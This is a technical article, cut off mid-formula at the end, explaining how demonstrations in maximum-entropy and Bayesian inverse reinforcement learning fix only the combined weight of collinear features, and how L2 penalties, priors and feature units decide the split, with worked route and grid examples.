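# How priors and regularizers split credit among collinear features in maximum-entropy and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

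## Linear rewards, demonstrations and features that move together

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from its recorded behaviour. It represents the agent's goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. An IRL method receives everything except the reward function, together with demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example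 of a self-driving car merging into a congested freeway. Recordings of earlier drivers on entry ramps provide evidence about how a typical driver trades speed against safety.

Many IRL methods write the reward as a weighted sum of named features, such as speed or distance to the nearest car, and estimate the weights. People use these weights to infer what the demonstrator cares about, but this is unreliable when two features rise and fall together, because the demonstrations then determine only their combined weight. Another part of the fitting procedure divides that total between them, which may be a penalty on large weights, a prior distribution, or the numerical routine.

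A broader version of this ambiguity has been known since the start of IRL. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions under which an observed policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal. The set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. It includes every constant reward, such as zero everywhere, because all policies are optimal under a constant reward. They therefore preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the full objective, which also subtracts a multiple of the summed absolute rewards to favour sparse solutions. IRL has therefore used an L1 penalty since 2000, although in that objective it applied to the rewards of individual states.

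Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled the reward as a weighted sum of features and looked for policies whose average features match the expert's. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) inferred a probability distribution over rewards instead of searching for a single one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the probabilistic model that much later work uses. These methods did not remove the ambiguity, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces IRL as an ill-posed problem with infinitely many solutions.

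### Why designers use named features

A linear reward has the form

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

where each φ is a feature of state s and action a, and each w is its weight. Because the reward is a sum, the reward of a whole trajectory is also a weighted sum, w·f, where f holds the total of each feature along the trajectory.

Abbeel and Ng explained the appeal with highway driving. A driver balances following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently and list these considerations, but they did not believe they could confidently weight them to specify a reward for driving well. With IRL, the designer chooses the features and the algorithm infers their weights from demonstrations.

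Linear rewards also transfer between settings that have the same features, an advantage that *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) acknowledges even though it moves beyond linear models. People can interpret linear rewards, too. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) accepts a narrower class of functions than a neural network would allow, partly because interpretable costs matter for understanding human movement and for robots that work with people.

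Recent studies still use linear rewards. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, recorded 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people riding side by side and talking. They fitted a linear reward and published a table with one weight per term, including 3.00 for speed, 2.00 for the distance between the vehicles and 0.53 for the angle between them. They had divided each term by a scale so that equal weights would mean equal influence, which encourages readers to compare the weights. Several of the published weights differ from the fitted ones, because a fit to single instants misses problems that build up over a run. The learning-based baseline in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) is a linear reward over speed deviation, accelerations, jerk and two distance features,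 learned from 819 vehicles.

Abbeel and Ng also published a table of learned weights, for five driving styles in a simulator. They observed that the weights "generally make intuitive sense", but warned in the same sentence that their theory guarantees nothing about them. The theory does guarantee performance. If a learned policy's average features lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then for any weight vector of length at most 1 the two policies' rewards differ by at most ε. The bound holds for the expert's true weights, whatever they are, so the method can imitate the expert well without finding them.

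### Two models of the demonstrator

Maximum-entropy IRL assigns a probability to each whole trajectory τ:

p(τ | w) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. The method is called maximum entropy because many distributions over trajectories reproduce the average features of the demonstrations, and Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond matching those averages. The formula is exact when actions have deterministic outcomes. For random outcomes, they used an approximation.

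Fitting the weights means maximizing the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Per demonstration, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the corresponding feature's average in the demonstrations minus its average under the fitted model. This difference, the feature mismatch, is zero at the best fit if there is no penalty. The maximum-entropy principle thus determines a single distribution over trajectories, but when features are collinear, many sets of weights produce that distribution.

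Bayesian IRL, in Ramachandran and Amir's version, models single actions:

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(αQ*(s, a′))

Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The expression is a softmax: it exponentiates the value of every available action and divides by the total. α represents confidence in the demonstrator's skill. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows the best action gets nearly all the probability. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior over rewards and normalizing gives the posterior distribution. Ramachandran and Amir put their priors on the rewards of individual states, but with a linear reward it is natural to put the prior on the weights.

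The two likelihoods can assign different probabilities to the same path. Ziebart and colleagues give an example of a small network with three equally good paths between two points, where two of the paths share their first step. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a third of the probability. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the path with its own first step gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. If the agent makes only one choice and nothing follows it, Q* is the reward of the chosen option, and the two formulas are identical when α = 1.

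### Why a penalty amounts to a prior

In practice people seldom maximize the likelihood alone. They subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. Bayes' theorem shows in three lines what the penalty does, with D for the demonstrations:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

log p(w | D) = log p(D | w) + log p(w) + constant

log p(w | D) = log p(D | w) − penalty(w) + constant, if penalty(w) = −log p(w)

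The weights that maximize the penalized likelihood therefore also maximize the posterior density, and are called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ² on each weight gives the L2 penalty, Σwⱼ²/(2σ²). A Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−|wⱼ|/b), gives the L1 penalty, Σ|wⱼ|/b. A flat prior gives no penalty.

*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) used this correspondence to recast much of the earlier literature. Its table lists maximum-entropy IRL without a penalty as MAP estimation under a uniform prior, and maximum margin planning as MAP estimation under a Gaussian prior. Ramachandran and Amir had already shown that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, provided the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified. Ramachandran and Amir preferred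 the posterior mean, however, because the posterior often has several peaks. Choi and Kim favoured the MAP estimate, arguing that the mean averages over many rewards that contradict the observed behaviour.

Because of this correspondence, choosing a penalty also means assuming that some weights are more plausible than others, even if nobody intended to. Morales and Ferreri maximized the average log-likelihood over 900 samples minus 0.001 times the sum of squared weights. Multiplying by 900 gives a penalty of 0.9 times the sum of squares on the total log-likelihood. This matches a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of about 0.75, cut off at zero because they allowed no negative weights. With 9,000 samples and the same setting, the implied standard deviation would be about 0.24.

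### Features that move together

Features are collinear when one of them is exactly or nearly a linear function of the others over the trajectories being considered. Five features in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator are exactly collinear. They indicate whether the car is off the road to the left, in the left, middle or right lane, or off the road to the right. At any moment one indicator equals 1 and the others equal 0, so each is one minus the sum of the rest. In the demonstration of the driving style Abbeel and Ng called "nice", the five averages are 0, 0.13, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.07, which add up to one.

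Adding the same number to all five position weights changes the reward of every trajectory of a given length by the same amount, so the best way to drive stays the same. The published weights for this style are 0.0077 for the left lane, 0.0078 for the middle lane and 0.0318 for the right lane. Subtracting 0.01 from all five weights makes the left and middle lane weights negative without changing behaviour. The demonstration therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the driver mildly likes the left lane, though a reader of the table might draw it. The demonstration does provide evidence about the difference of 0.0241 between the right and left lane weights, which is the same in both versions.

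The taxi study for which Ziebart and colleagues developed the maximum-entropy model seems to have the same property. They described each route through Pittsburgh by 22 numbers: miles on each type of road, miles in each speed class, miles on roads with each number of lanes, and counts of each kind of turn. If every road segment has one type and one speed class, the miles by type add up to the length of the route, and so do the miles by speed. Raising the cost per mile of every road type and lowering that of every speed class by the same amount would then leave the cost of every route unchanged. The paper includes a chart of learned costs by road type, in seconds, and the ratios between its bars depend on which of these equivalent sets of costs the fit produced.

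Approximate collinearity is harder to spot. Morales and Ferreri considered a feature for how far one vehicle is ahead of the other, then gave it zero weight because the distance and angle between the vehicles already imply it. That relation is nonlinear, so the features are collinear only to the extent that the vehicles stay close to one formation. Features can also conflict. In a simulated task, Mehrdad and colleagues penalized both distance from the goal and the size of the state itself, and found that this conflict made the two costs hard to tune. A competing algorithm left too much weight on the state-size cost, and the simulated object drifted back toward its starting point near the end of its run.

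Theoretical results often exclude collinear features by assumption. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which demonstrations from several experts identify a linear reward, and its theorem assumes that the features are linearly independent.

### The running example

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes. Route A is paved and lit, and route B is neither. Feature 1 is 1 if a route is paved and 0 otherwise, and feature 2 is 1 if it is lit and 0 otherwise, so route A has features (1, 1) and route B has (0, 0). The agent takes route A in 80 of 100 demonstrations.

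The reward of route A is w₁ + w₂ and the reward of route B is 0. Both likelihoods, with α = 1, give

P(A) = exp(w₁ + w₂) / (exp(w₁ + w₂) + 1) = sigmoid(w₁ + w₂)

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Write s for the total weight w₁ + w₂. The log-likelihood of the 100 choices is 80 log sigmoid(s) + 20 log(1 − sigmoid(s)), and its slope in s is 80 − 100 sigmoid(s). The slope is zero when sigmoid(s) = 0.8, which gives s = log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 = 1.386.

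That is one equation for two unknowns. Setting the feature mismatch to zero does not supply another, because paving and lighting both average 0.8 in the demonstrations and both average P(A) under the model. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1.386 fits as well as any other, and these three do:

| w₁ (paved) | w₂ (lit) | Total weight | P(A) | Log-likelihood | A natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
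| 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.80 | −50.04 | Wants paving, indifferent to light |
| 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.80 | −50.04 | Values both equally |
| 3.386 | −2 | 1.386 | 0.80 | −50.04 | Wants paving badly, dislikes light |

The three readings describe people who would choose differently if offered a route that was paved but dark. A million more choices between A and B would give a more precise estimate of the total weight, but all three pairs would still fit the data equally well. A program that fits this model still returns one pair, so something other than the data must determine which one.

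## Why demonstrations fix the total weight but not the split

In the running example, the log-likelihood is constant along a line in weight space. Its first and second derivatives show when this happens with other feature sets, and how precisely the demonstrations determine the split when features are only nearly collinear.

### Slope and curvature of the log-likelihood

For n demonstrations τ₁, …, τₙ, the maximum-entropy log-likelihood is

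L(w) = Σᵢ w·f(τᵢ) − n log Z(w)

The first term is linear in the weights. Differentiating log Z(w) gives

∂ log Z / ∂wⱼ = Σ_τ fⱼ(τ) exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w) = E_w[fⱼ]

which is the average of feature j under the model. With f̄ⱼ for its average in the demonstrations, the slope is

∂L / ∂wⱼ = n (f̄ⱼ − E_w[fⱼ])

or n times the feature mismatch. The demonstrated averages do not depend on w, so they drop out of the second derivative:

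∂²L / ∂wⱼ∂wₘ = −n (E_w[fⱼfₘ] − E_w[fⱼ] E_w[fₘ]) = −n Cov_w(fⱼ, fₘ)

The curvature of the log-likelihood is therefore −n times the covariance of the features under the model, where n is the number of demonstrations. Along a direction v in the space of weights, the second derivative is −n Var_w(v·f), where v·f = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + …. A variance is never negative, so the log-likelihood can have a flat ridge but not several separate peaks.

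The ridge appears when some combination v·f has zero variance, meaning it takes the same value c on every possible trajectory. Adding t·v to the weights then multiplies both exp(w·f) for every trajectory and Z(w) by exp(tc). The probabilities don't change, so demonstrations can't determine the weights along v. The model gives every possible trajectory some probability, so a combination with zero variance at one set of weights has zero variance at all of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for linear rewards in general, including continuous states and actions. They showed that two weight vectors produce the same distribution over trajectories exactly when their difference is a direction of zero curvature, and that these directions are the same at all weights.

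In the running example, each feature has variance 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at the best fit, and their covariance is also 0.16. All four second derivatives therefore equal −100 × 0.16 = −16. They cancel along (1, −1), the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, so the second derivative in that direction is zero. The second derivative with respect to the total weight s is −16, which gives a standard error (the typical error due to chance in the demonstrations) of 1/√16 = 0.25. The estimated total weight from the hundred choices is therefore 1.386 ± 0.25. Ten thousand choices in the same proportions would reduce the standard error to 0.025.

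If the variance of v·f is small but not zero, moving the weights a distance t from the best fit along v lowers the log-likelihood only slightly, by about n t² Var_w(v·f)/2. With n = 100 demonstrations and a variance of 0.001, moving a distance of 1 lowers it by 0.05, which makes the demonstrations only 5% less probable.

### Two features with correlation r

Suppose two features, each rescaled to have variance 1 under the model, have correlation r. Their covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and r off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), which changes the total weight, and (1, −1), which changes only the split. The corresponding eigenvalues, 1 + r and 1 − r, are the curvatures in those directions. As r approaches 1, the curvature along the total weight approaches its maximum of 2, while the curvature along the split goes to zero.

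For many demonstrations, and if the model is correct and actions have deterministic outcomes, the covariance of the estimated weights is the inverse of this matrix divided by n. This gives

Var(ŵ₁) = 1 / (n(1 − r²))

Var(ŵ₁ + ŵ₂) = 2 / (n(1 + r))

Var(ŵ₁ − ŵ₂) = 2 / (n(1 − r))

Statisticians call the factor 1/(1 − r²) the variance inflation factor. It compares the variance of a single weight with what it would be if the features were uncorrelated, and so also shows how many times more demonstrations the same precision requires. With 100 demonstrations:

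| Correlation r | Variance inflation factor | Standard error of one weight | Standard error of the total weight | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 2.24 | 0.10 | 4.47 |

The total weight becomes slightly more precise as the correlation rises, while the individual weights become useless.

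With more than two features, the factor for feature j is 1/(1 − Rⱼ²), where Rⱼ² is the share of the feature's variance explained by a linear regression on all the other features. This factor can be large even when every pairwise correlation is moderate. For example, if a car is equally often in each of three lanes, any two lane indicators have a correlation of only −0.5. But the three indicators always add up to one, so R² is 1 for each and the factor is infinite.

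The same arithmetic explains why fits without a penalty often return large weights of opposite sign. An unpenalized fit must remove the whole feature mismatch, including the part due to chance. Suppose both true weights are 0.693, and by chance the demonstrated average of feature 1 is 0.01 above its expected value while that of feature 2 is 0.01 below. To match this gap of 0.02, the fit must change the difference between the weights by about 0.02/(1 − r). At r = 0.99 that is 2, and the estimates become 1.69 and −0.31. With 100 demonstrations, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.014, so a gap of 0.02 is unremarkable. At r = 0.999 a typical gap is only 0.0045, but dividing it by 0.001 produces weights of about 2.9 and −1.5. The errors in the two weights have opposite signs because they nearly cancel in the sum. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and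 colleagues, 2026) traces unstable weights in ordinary regression to the same small eigenvalues.

Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, found this problem in a simulated two-joint arm. Inverse optimal control is control engineers' name for much the same task as IRL, usually with costs in place of rewards. They generated a reaching movement from known weights on five cost terms, added noise of between 0.1 and 10 degrees to the joint angles, and estimated the weights again. At some noise levels, the recovered weights were wrong although the recovered movement matched the true one. They attributed this to correlated cost terms, such as joint velocity and joint jerk, which make the best movement insensitive to some changes in the weights. Each fit used a single trajectory, and they planned to use more. The formulas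 above imply that extra trajectories improve the estimates slowly unless they come from tasks in which velocity and jerk vary separately.

Theoretical guarantees can hold while the split is badly wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that the squared error of the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, but they weight the error in each direction by the curvature there. For the two features above, their measure is

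(1 + r)/2 × (error in the total)² + (1 − r)/2 × (error in the difference)²

When two features have correlation r = 0.99, an error of 1 in their total weight adds 0.995 to the curvature-weighted squared error, while an error of 1 in the difference between their weights adds 0.005. This is the right measure for imitation because it tracks how far the fitted distribution over trajectories is from the best one. The main theorem also requires more demonstrations as the smallest curvature shrinks. If that curvature is zero, the analysis can still work if we treat all splits of the same total weight as equivalent.

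### Which trajectories have to separate the features

These formulas take the covariance over the trajectories the agent could have followed, weighted by their probabilities under the model. Features can therefore coincide in every demonstration and still have separate, well-determined weights.

Add a third route to the running example. Route C is paved but dark, with features (1, 0), and it was open to the agent throughout. The demonstrations are the same as before: 80 choices of A, 20 of B and none of C. In these records paving and lighting are still perfectly correlated, but Z(w) now contains a term for route C, and the splits no longer fit equally well:

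| w₁ (paved) | w₂ (lit) | Log-likelihood without route C | Log-likelihood with route C available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.386 | −2 | −50.04 | −243.35 |
| 1.386 | 0 | −50.04 | −108.82 |
| 0.693 | 0.693 | −50.04 | −83.69 |
| −2 | 3.386 | −50.04 | −52.71 |

An agent that valued paving but not light would have taken route C as often as route A, so the absence of trips on C is evidence against that split. It also leaves the unpenalized fit without a finite solution, because the log-likelihood keeps rising toward −50.04 as w₁ falls and w₂ rises without limit. Adding five trips on route C would make the solution finite. The ratio of C to B would give w₁ = log(5/20) = −1.386, and the ratio of A to B would again give a total of 1.386, so w₂ would be 2.773. The standard errors would be 0.25 for the total, as before, and about 0.5 for each weight.

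The list of alternatives is therefore part of the evidence, and in continuous problems a program has to construct it. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) learned rewards from recordings of drivers at roundabouts. For each demonstration, they replaced Z(w) with a sum over sampled trajectories that have the same start and goal. The slope then depends on the difference between the demonstrated features and their weighted average over the samples, and the curvature depends on the features' covariance within the samples.

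Their sampler generates collision-free paths, smooths them, and then varies the speed around the fastest profile that physical limits allow. These choices make the computation feasible but restrict which features can be distinguished. On a given path, speed determines lateral acceleration. If all the samples follow similar paths at similar speeds, a feature for lateral acceleration and one for deviation from the speed limit will change almost in proportion, even if other drivable trajectories would distinguish them. In the running example, a sampler that generated only routes A and B would restore the exact tie between the splits.

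Wu and colleagues also resampled their trajectories so that each occupied region of feature space held roughly the same number, because uneven sampling biases the estimated probabilities. Resampling changes the covariance too, and can make rare combinations of features count for more, but it cannot add combinations that the sampler never produced.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour divide the covariance of the features into a part due to the agent's actions and a part due to random outcomes. In the version of the maximum-entropy model where the agent cannot foresee those outcomes, only the part due to actions contributes to the curvature. If the lamps on route A fail on one day in ten, and the agent finds out only after setting off, the choice between A and B depends on w₁ + 0.9w₂, and the split is as undetermined as before. In the recorded trips, however, the correlation between paving and lighting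 is only about 0.8, which gives a variance inflation factor of 2.8, too low to reveal the problem.

### Rank conditions from inverse optimal control

Some inverse optimal control methods assume that the demonstrator is exactly optimal and do not compare the demonstration with explicit alternatives. At an optimum, small changes to the trajectory do not improve the total cost to first order. This condition gives linear equations for the weights, whose coefficients come from the derivatives of the features and of the system's dynamics along the observed trajectory.

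Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, collect these equations in a "recovery matrix". The unknowns are the k feature weights and d further numbers, one per state dimension, which summarize the influence of the trajectory beyond the observed stretch. The true weights always solve the equations, and so does any multiple of them, because doubling every cost leaves the best trajectory unchanged. The weights are therefore unique up to scale if the matrix's rank, its number of independent equations, is k + d − 1. (Maximum-entropy IRL also recovers the scale, since it infers how strongly the agent prefers one option from choices like the 80-to-20 division.) Two identical features give the matrix two identical columns, so weight can shift from one feature to the other while the equations still hold, and the rank stays below k + d − 1.

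Jin and colleagues proved two results that distinguish a shortage of data from collinearity. Under a mild condition on the dynamics, observing more of the trajectory never lowers the rank and may raise it. But if another combination of the candidate features also makes the trajectory optimal, the rank stays below k + d − 1 however long the observation lasts. A longer list of candidate features is therefore more likely to include the features that matter, but also more likely to contain a second combination that explains the same trajectory.

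Their simulation shows how much trajectories can vary in how informative they are. A system with two state variables and one control input followed the optimal path for weights of 0.507, 0.845 and 0.169, and came nearly to rest within ten steps. Their method recovered the weights after about 20 observations, whichever step the observations started from. Earlier methods, which ignore everything after the observed steps, needed 25 observations when starting from the first step and 60 from the third. From later starting points, they settled on incorrect weights of 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924 until the observations reached the end of the run.

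The exact rank is of little use with noisy data, because noise makes almost any matrix appear to have full rank. Jin and colleagues instead divide the matrix's second-smallest singular value by its smallest. Singular values measure how strongly the equations constrain each direction, much as eigenvalues do for the covariance. A large ratio means that one direction solves the equations far better than any other. If the ratio is near 1, at least two directions solve them about equally well.

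### Features that coincide in every state

Exact collinearity over trajectories can arise in two ways, with different consequences outside the original environment. Suppose a small grid has two rows of two cells, separated by a wall. The agent starts on the left, enters either row, passes through both cells in that row and reaches the goal on the right. It takes the upper row in 80 of 100 demonstrations.

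| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Upper row | paved and lit | plain |
| Lower row | plain | plain |

Every cell here is either paved and lit or has neither feature, so its reward is either w₁ + w₂ or 0. The weights (1.386, 0), (0.693, 0.693) and (3.386, −2) all have the same sum, so they define the same reward function. Moving the goal, removing the wall or making the floor slippery cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires a new kind of cell, such as one that is paved but unlit.

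### Features whose totals coincide in one environment

Now move the lighting to the second cell of the upper row:

| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Upper row | paved | lit |
| Lower row | plain | plain |

A path through the upper row still has totals of (1, 1), and a path through the lower row still has totals of (0, 0). The log-likelihood is the same as in the first grid, so the demonstrations again fix only the sum w₁ + w₂ = 1.386. But the three pairs of weights now define different reward functions, because they assign different rewards to the paved cell and the lit cell.

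The difference appears when the wall is open and the agent can change rows between the first and second cells without penalty, because it can then take the paved cell and skip the lit one. The model gives that path a probability of 40% under weights of (1.386, 0), 22% under (0.693, 0.693) and 85% under (3.386, −2). In the first grid, the corresponding path would have a probability of 40% under all three.

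Bayesian IRL has the same ambiguity, but along a slightly different line of weights. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lit cell counts for less because it comes one step later, so the agent's choice fixes w₁ + 0.9w₂ instead of w₁ + w₂.

In the second grid, shifting weight between the two features is a case of potential shaping, which changes the reward without changing behaviour. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and shaping adds Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] to the reward, where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Without discounting or randomness, these additions cancel along a trajectory except at its two ends, so all trajectories between the same endpoints gain the same amount. Raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 1 adds 1 to the reward in the paved cell and subtracts 1 in the lit cell. A potential of −1 in the lit cell and 0 elsewhere has the same effect. Once the wall is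 open, the paved cell no longer has to lead to the lit cell, and no potential produces that change of reward.

Routes over hills show the same effect. Metres climbed minus metres descended equals the height difference between the start and the destination, so it is the same for every route between them. If the model compares only routes with the same endpoints, the data therefore determine only the sum of the weights on climbing and descending. Recording trips between thousands of pairs of places does not help, because the height difference cancels within each comparison.

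If rewards may take any value for each state and action, shaping is always possible. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) writes out the whole set of rewards compatible with a given policy, with one reward for each choice of potential. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same result and adds that richer data cannot shrink the set. If rewards depend only on the state, the transitions determine whether any shaping is possible apart from adding a constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) studies this case by comparing the probabilities of different actions in the same state, which yields linear equations for the values of the states those actions lead to. The paved cell in the second grid offers only one way forward, so it has no action probabilities to compare.

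Using a short list of named features removes most of this freedom, because few potentials correspond to a change in the features' weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that demonstrations leave a change in the weights undetermined exactly when it changes the reward by a shaping term, apart from differences on events of probability zero. The extreme case is features that are equal in every state, where moving weight from one to another does not change the reward at all.

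Demonstrations from a second environment can therefore resolve the ambiguity in the second grid but not in the first. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a rank test for two experts who share a linear reward but act under different transition probabilities or discount factors. The unknowns are the feature weights and the value of every state for each expert. The weights are unique if the matrix of coefficients has as many independent columns as there are unknowns. A grid with the wall and a grid without it give different equations for the paved and lit cells, which can raise the rank. Features that coincide in every state give identical columns in both environments, so the matrix fails the test.

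## How an L2 penalty divides the weight

An L2 penalty always selects a single split, even between features that coincide in every state. The fit maximizes

L(w) − (λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and 1/λ is the variance of the corresponding Gaussian prior. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes such a term under the name weight decay. There it acts on the parameters of a neural network, whereas the results below are for linear rewards.

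### Each weight is a multiple of its feature mismatch

At the maximum, the slope with respect to every weight is zero:

n (f̄ⱼ − E_w[fⱼ]) − λwⱼ = 0

wⱼ = (n/λ)(f̄ⱼ − E_w[fⱼ])

An L2-penalized fit, unlike an unpenalized one, leaves some feature mismatch, and each weight equals its feature's remaining mismatch times n/λ. Identical features have the same mismatch, so they get the same weight.

With λ = 10 and the 100 route choices, n/λ is 10. If the designer lists only paving, the condition is w = 10(0.8 − sigmoid(w)), which gives w = 0.90. The model then chooses route A with probability 0.71, and the remaining mismatch is 0.09. If the designer lists both paving and lighting, the condition for each weight is w = 10(0.8 − sigmoid(2w)), which gives w = 0.54 for each and a total of 1.08.

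The equal split comes from the penalty, not the demonstrations. The likelihood depends only on w₁ + w₂, and among all pairs with a given sum, the pair with equal weights has the smallest sum of squares. As λ approaches zero, the weights remain equal and both approach 0.693, even though other pairs fit the demonstrations equally well. The same argument applies to the MAP estimate in Bayesian IRL with a Gaussian prior, because it requires only that the likelihood depend on the weights through their sum.

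The penalty on weights has an equivalent form as a penalty on mismatches. Rakhsha, Kemertas and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to correct a learned model of an environment, but the mathematics is the same. In the notation here, the penalized fit chooses the distribution q over trajectories that minimizes

−entropy(q) + (n/2λ) Σⱼ (f̄ⱼ − E_q[fⱼ])²

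Each feature the designer lists contributes one squared mismatch term. Listing a feature twice doubles its contribution, and doubling its values quadruples it. Rakhsha and colleagues accordingly note that, with a penalty, the choice of functions matters even between sets that can express the same combinations.

### Features that add up to a constant

The same condition applies to sums of weights. Abbeel and Ng's five lane indicators always add up to one, so the mismatch of their sum is zero over trajectories of equal length. Fitting them by maximum-entropy IRL with an L2 penalty would give five weights that add up to zero. Unless all five weights were zero, at least one would be negative, even if the driver disliked none of the five positions.

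*Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) describes a similar ambiguity in classification with several categories. Adding the same number to one feature's coefficient in every category leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, and a quadratic penalty is smallest when those coefficients average zero.

If the taxi features for miles by road type and miles by speed class each add up to the length of the route, the two groups have the same total mismatch. Under an L2 penalty, the weights on road types would add up to the same total as the weights on speed classes. With four road types and eight speed classes, the average road-type weight would be twice the average speed-class weight. A reader might conclude that drivers care more about road type, when the difference comes only from the designer dividing speed into more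 classes.

### The unit of measurement sets the credit

A common shorthand says that an L2 penalty spreads weight evenly over correlated features. *An Introduction to glmnet*, the guide to a widely used regression package, puts it more carefully: the penalty shrinks the coefficients of correlated predictors towards each other. Even this depends on the features having comparable scales. Suppose feature 2 is always c times feature 1. Its mismatch is then also c times as large, so

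w₂ = c w₁

When f₂ = cf₁, an L2 penalty gives w₂ = cw₁. Feature 2 therefore contributes w₂f₂ = c²w₁f₁ to the reward, which is c² times feature 1's contribution.

Suppose the designer measures lighting by the number of lamps, and route A has two. The features of route A become (1, 2). The condition for the first weight is then w₁ = 10(0.8 − sigmoid(5w₁)), which gives weights of about 0.25 and 0.50. Paving contributes 0.25 to the reward of route A and lighting contributes 0.99, or 80% of the total. If route A had ten lamps, lighting would contribute 99%. Changing the unit of a distance feature from kilometres to metres multiplies its values by 1,000, and so multiplies its contribution relative to a collinear feature by a million.

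| Features of route A | Weights | Contributions to reward | Total reward | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 1, 1 | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.39 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| 1, 2 | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.99 | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| 1, 10 | 0.01, 0.14 | 0.01, 1.36 | 1.38 | 0.80 |

Changing a feature's units can change the model's predictions as well as its weights. If we open the wall between the rows in the grid with a paved first cell and a lit second cell, a path can go through the paved cell and skip the lit one. The fitted model gives this path a 23% probability if both features equal 1, but 15% if lighting has the value 2, even though the demonstrations are the same.

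Discounting has a similar effect. In the Bayesian version of that grid, where the agent's choice fixes w₁ + 0.9w₂, a Gaussian prior makes the second weight 0.9 times the first.

Dividing each feature by some measure of its size removes the arbitrary unit, but the designer still has to choose the measure. If the designer divides the lamp count by 2, its maximum, the two features become identical and get 0.54 each. In the original units, the weights are 0.54 for paving and 0.27 per lamp, so rescaling changes the lighting weight from twice the paving weight to half of it. Dividing by the standard deviations in the demonstrations, 0.4 and 0.8, also equalizes the contributions, but it raises their total from 1.08 to 1.32 because it makes both features larger and so weakens the penalty. The scales that Morales and Ferreri chose for their terms therefore also affected the fitted weights.

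Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, worked out the effect for features that take only the values 0 and 1. They assumed a linear regression with uncorrelated features. Without noise, an L2 penalty multiplies the true coefficient by

n q(1 − q) / (n q(1 − q) + λs²)

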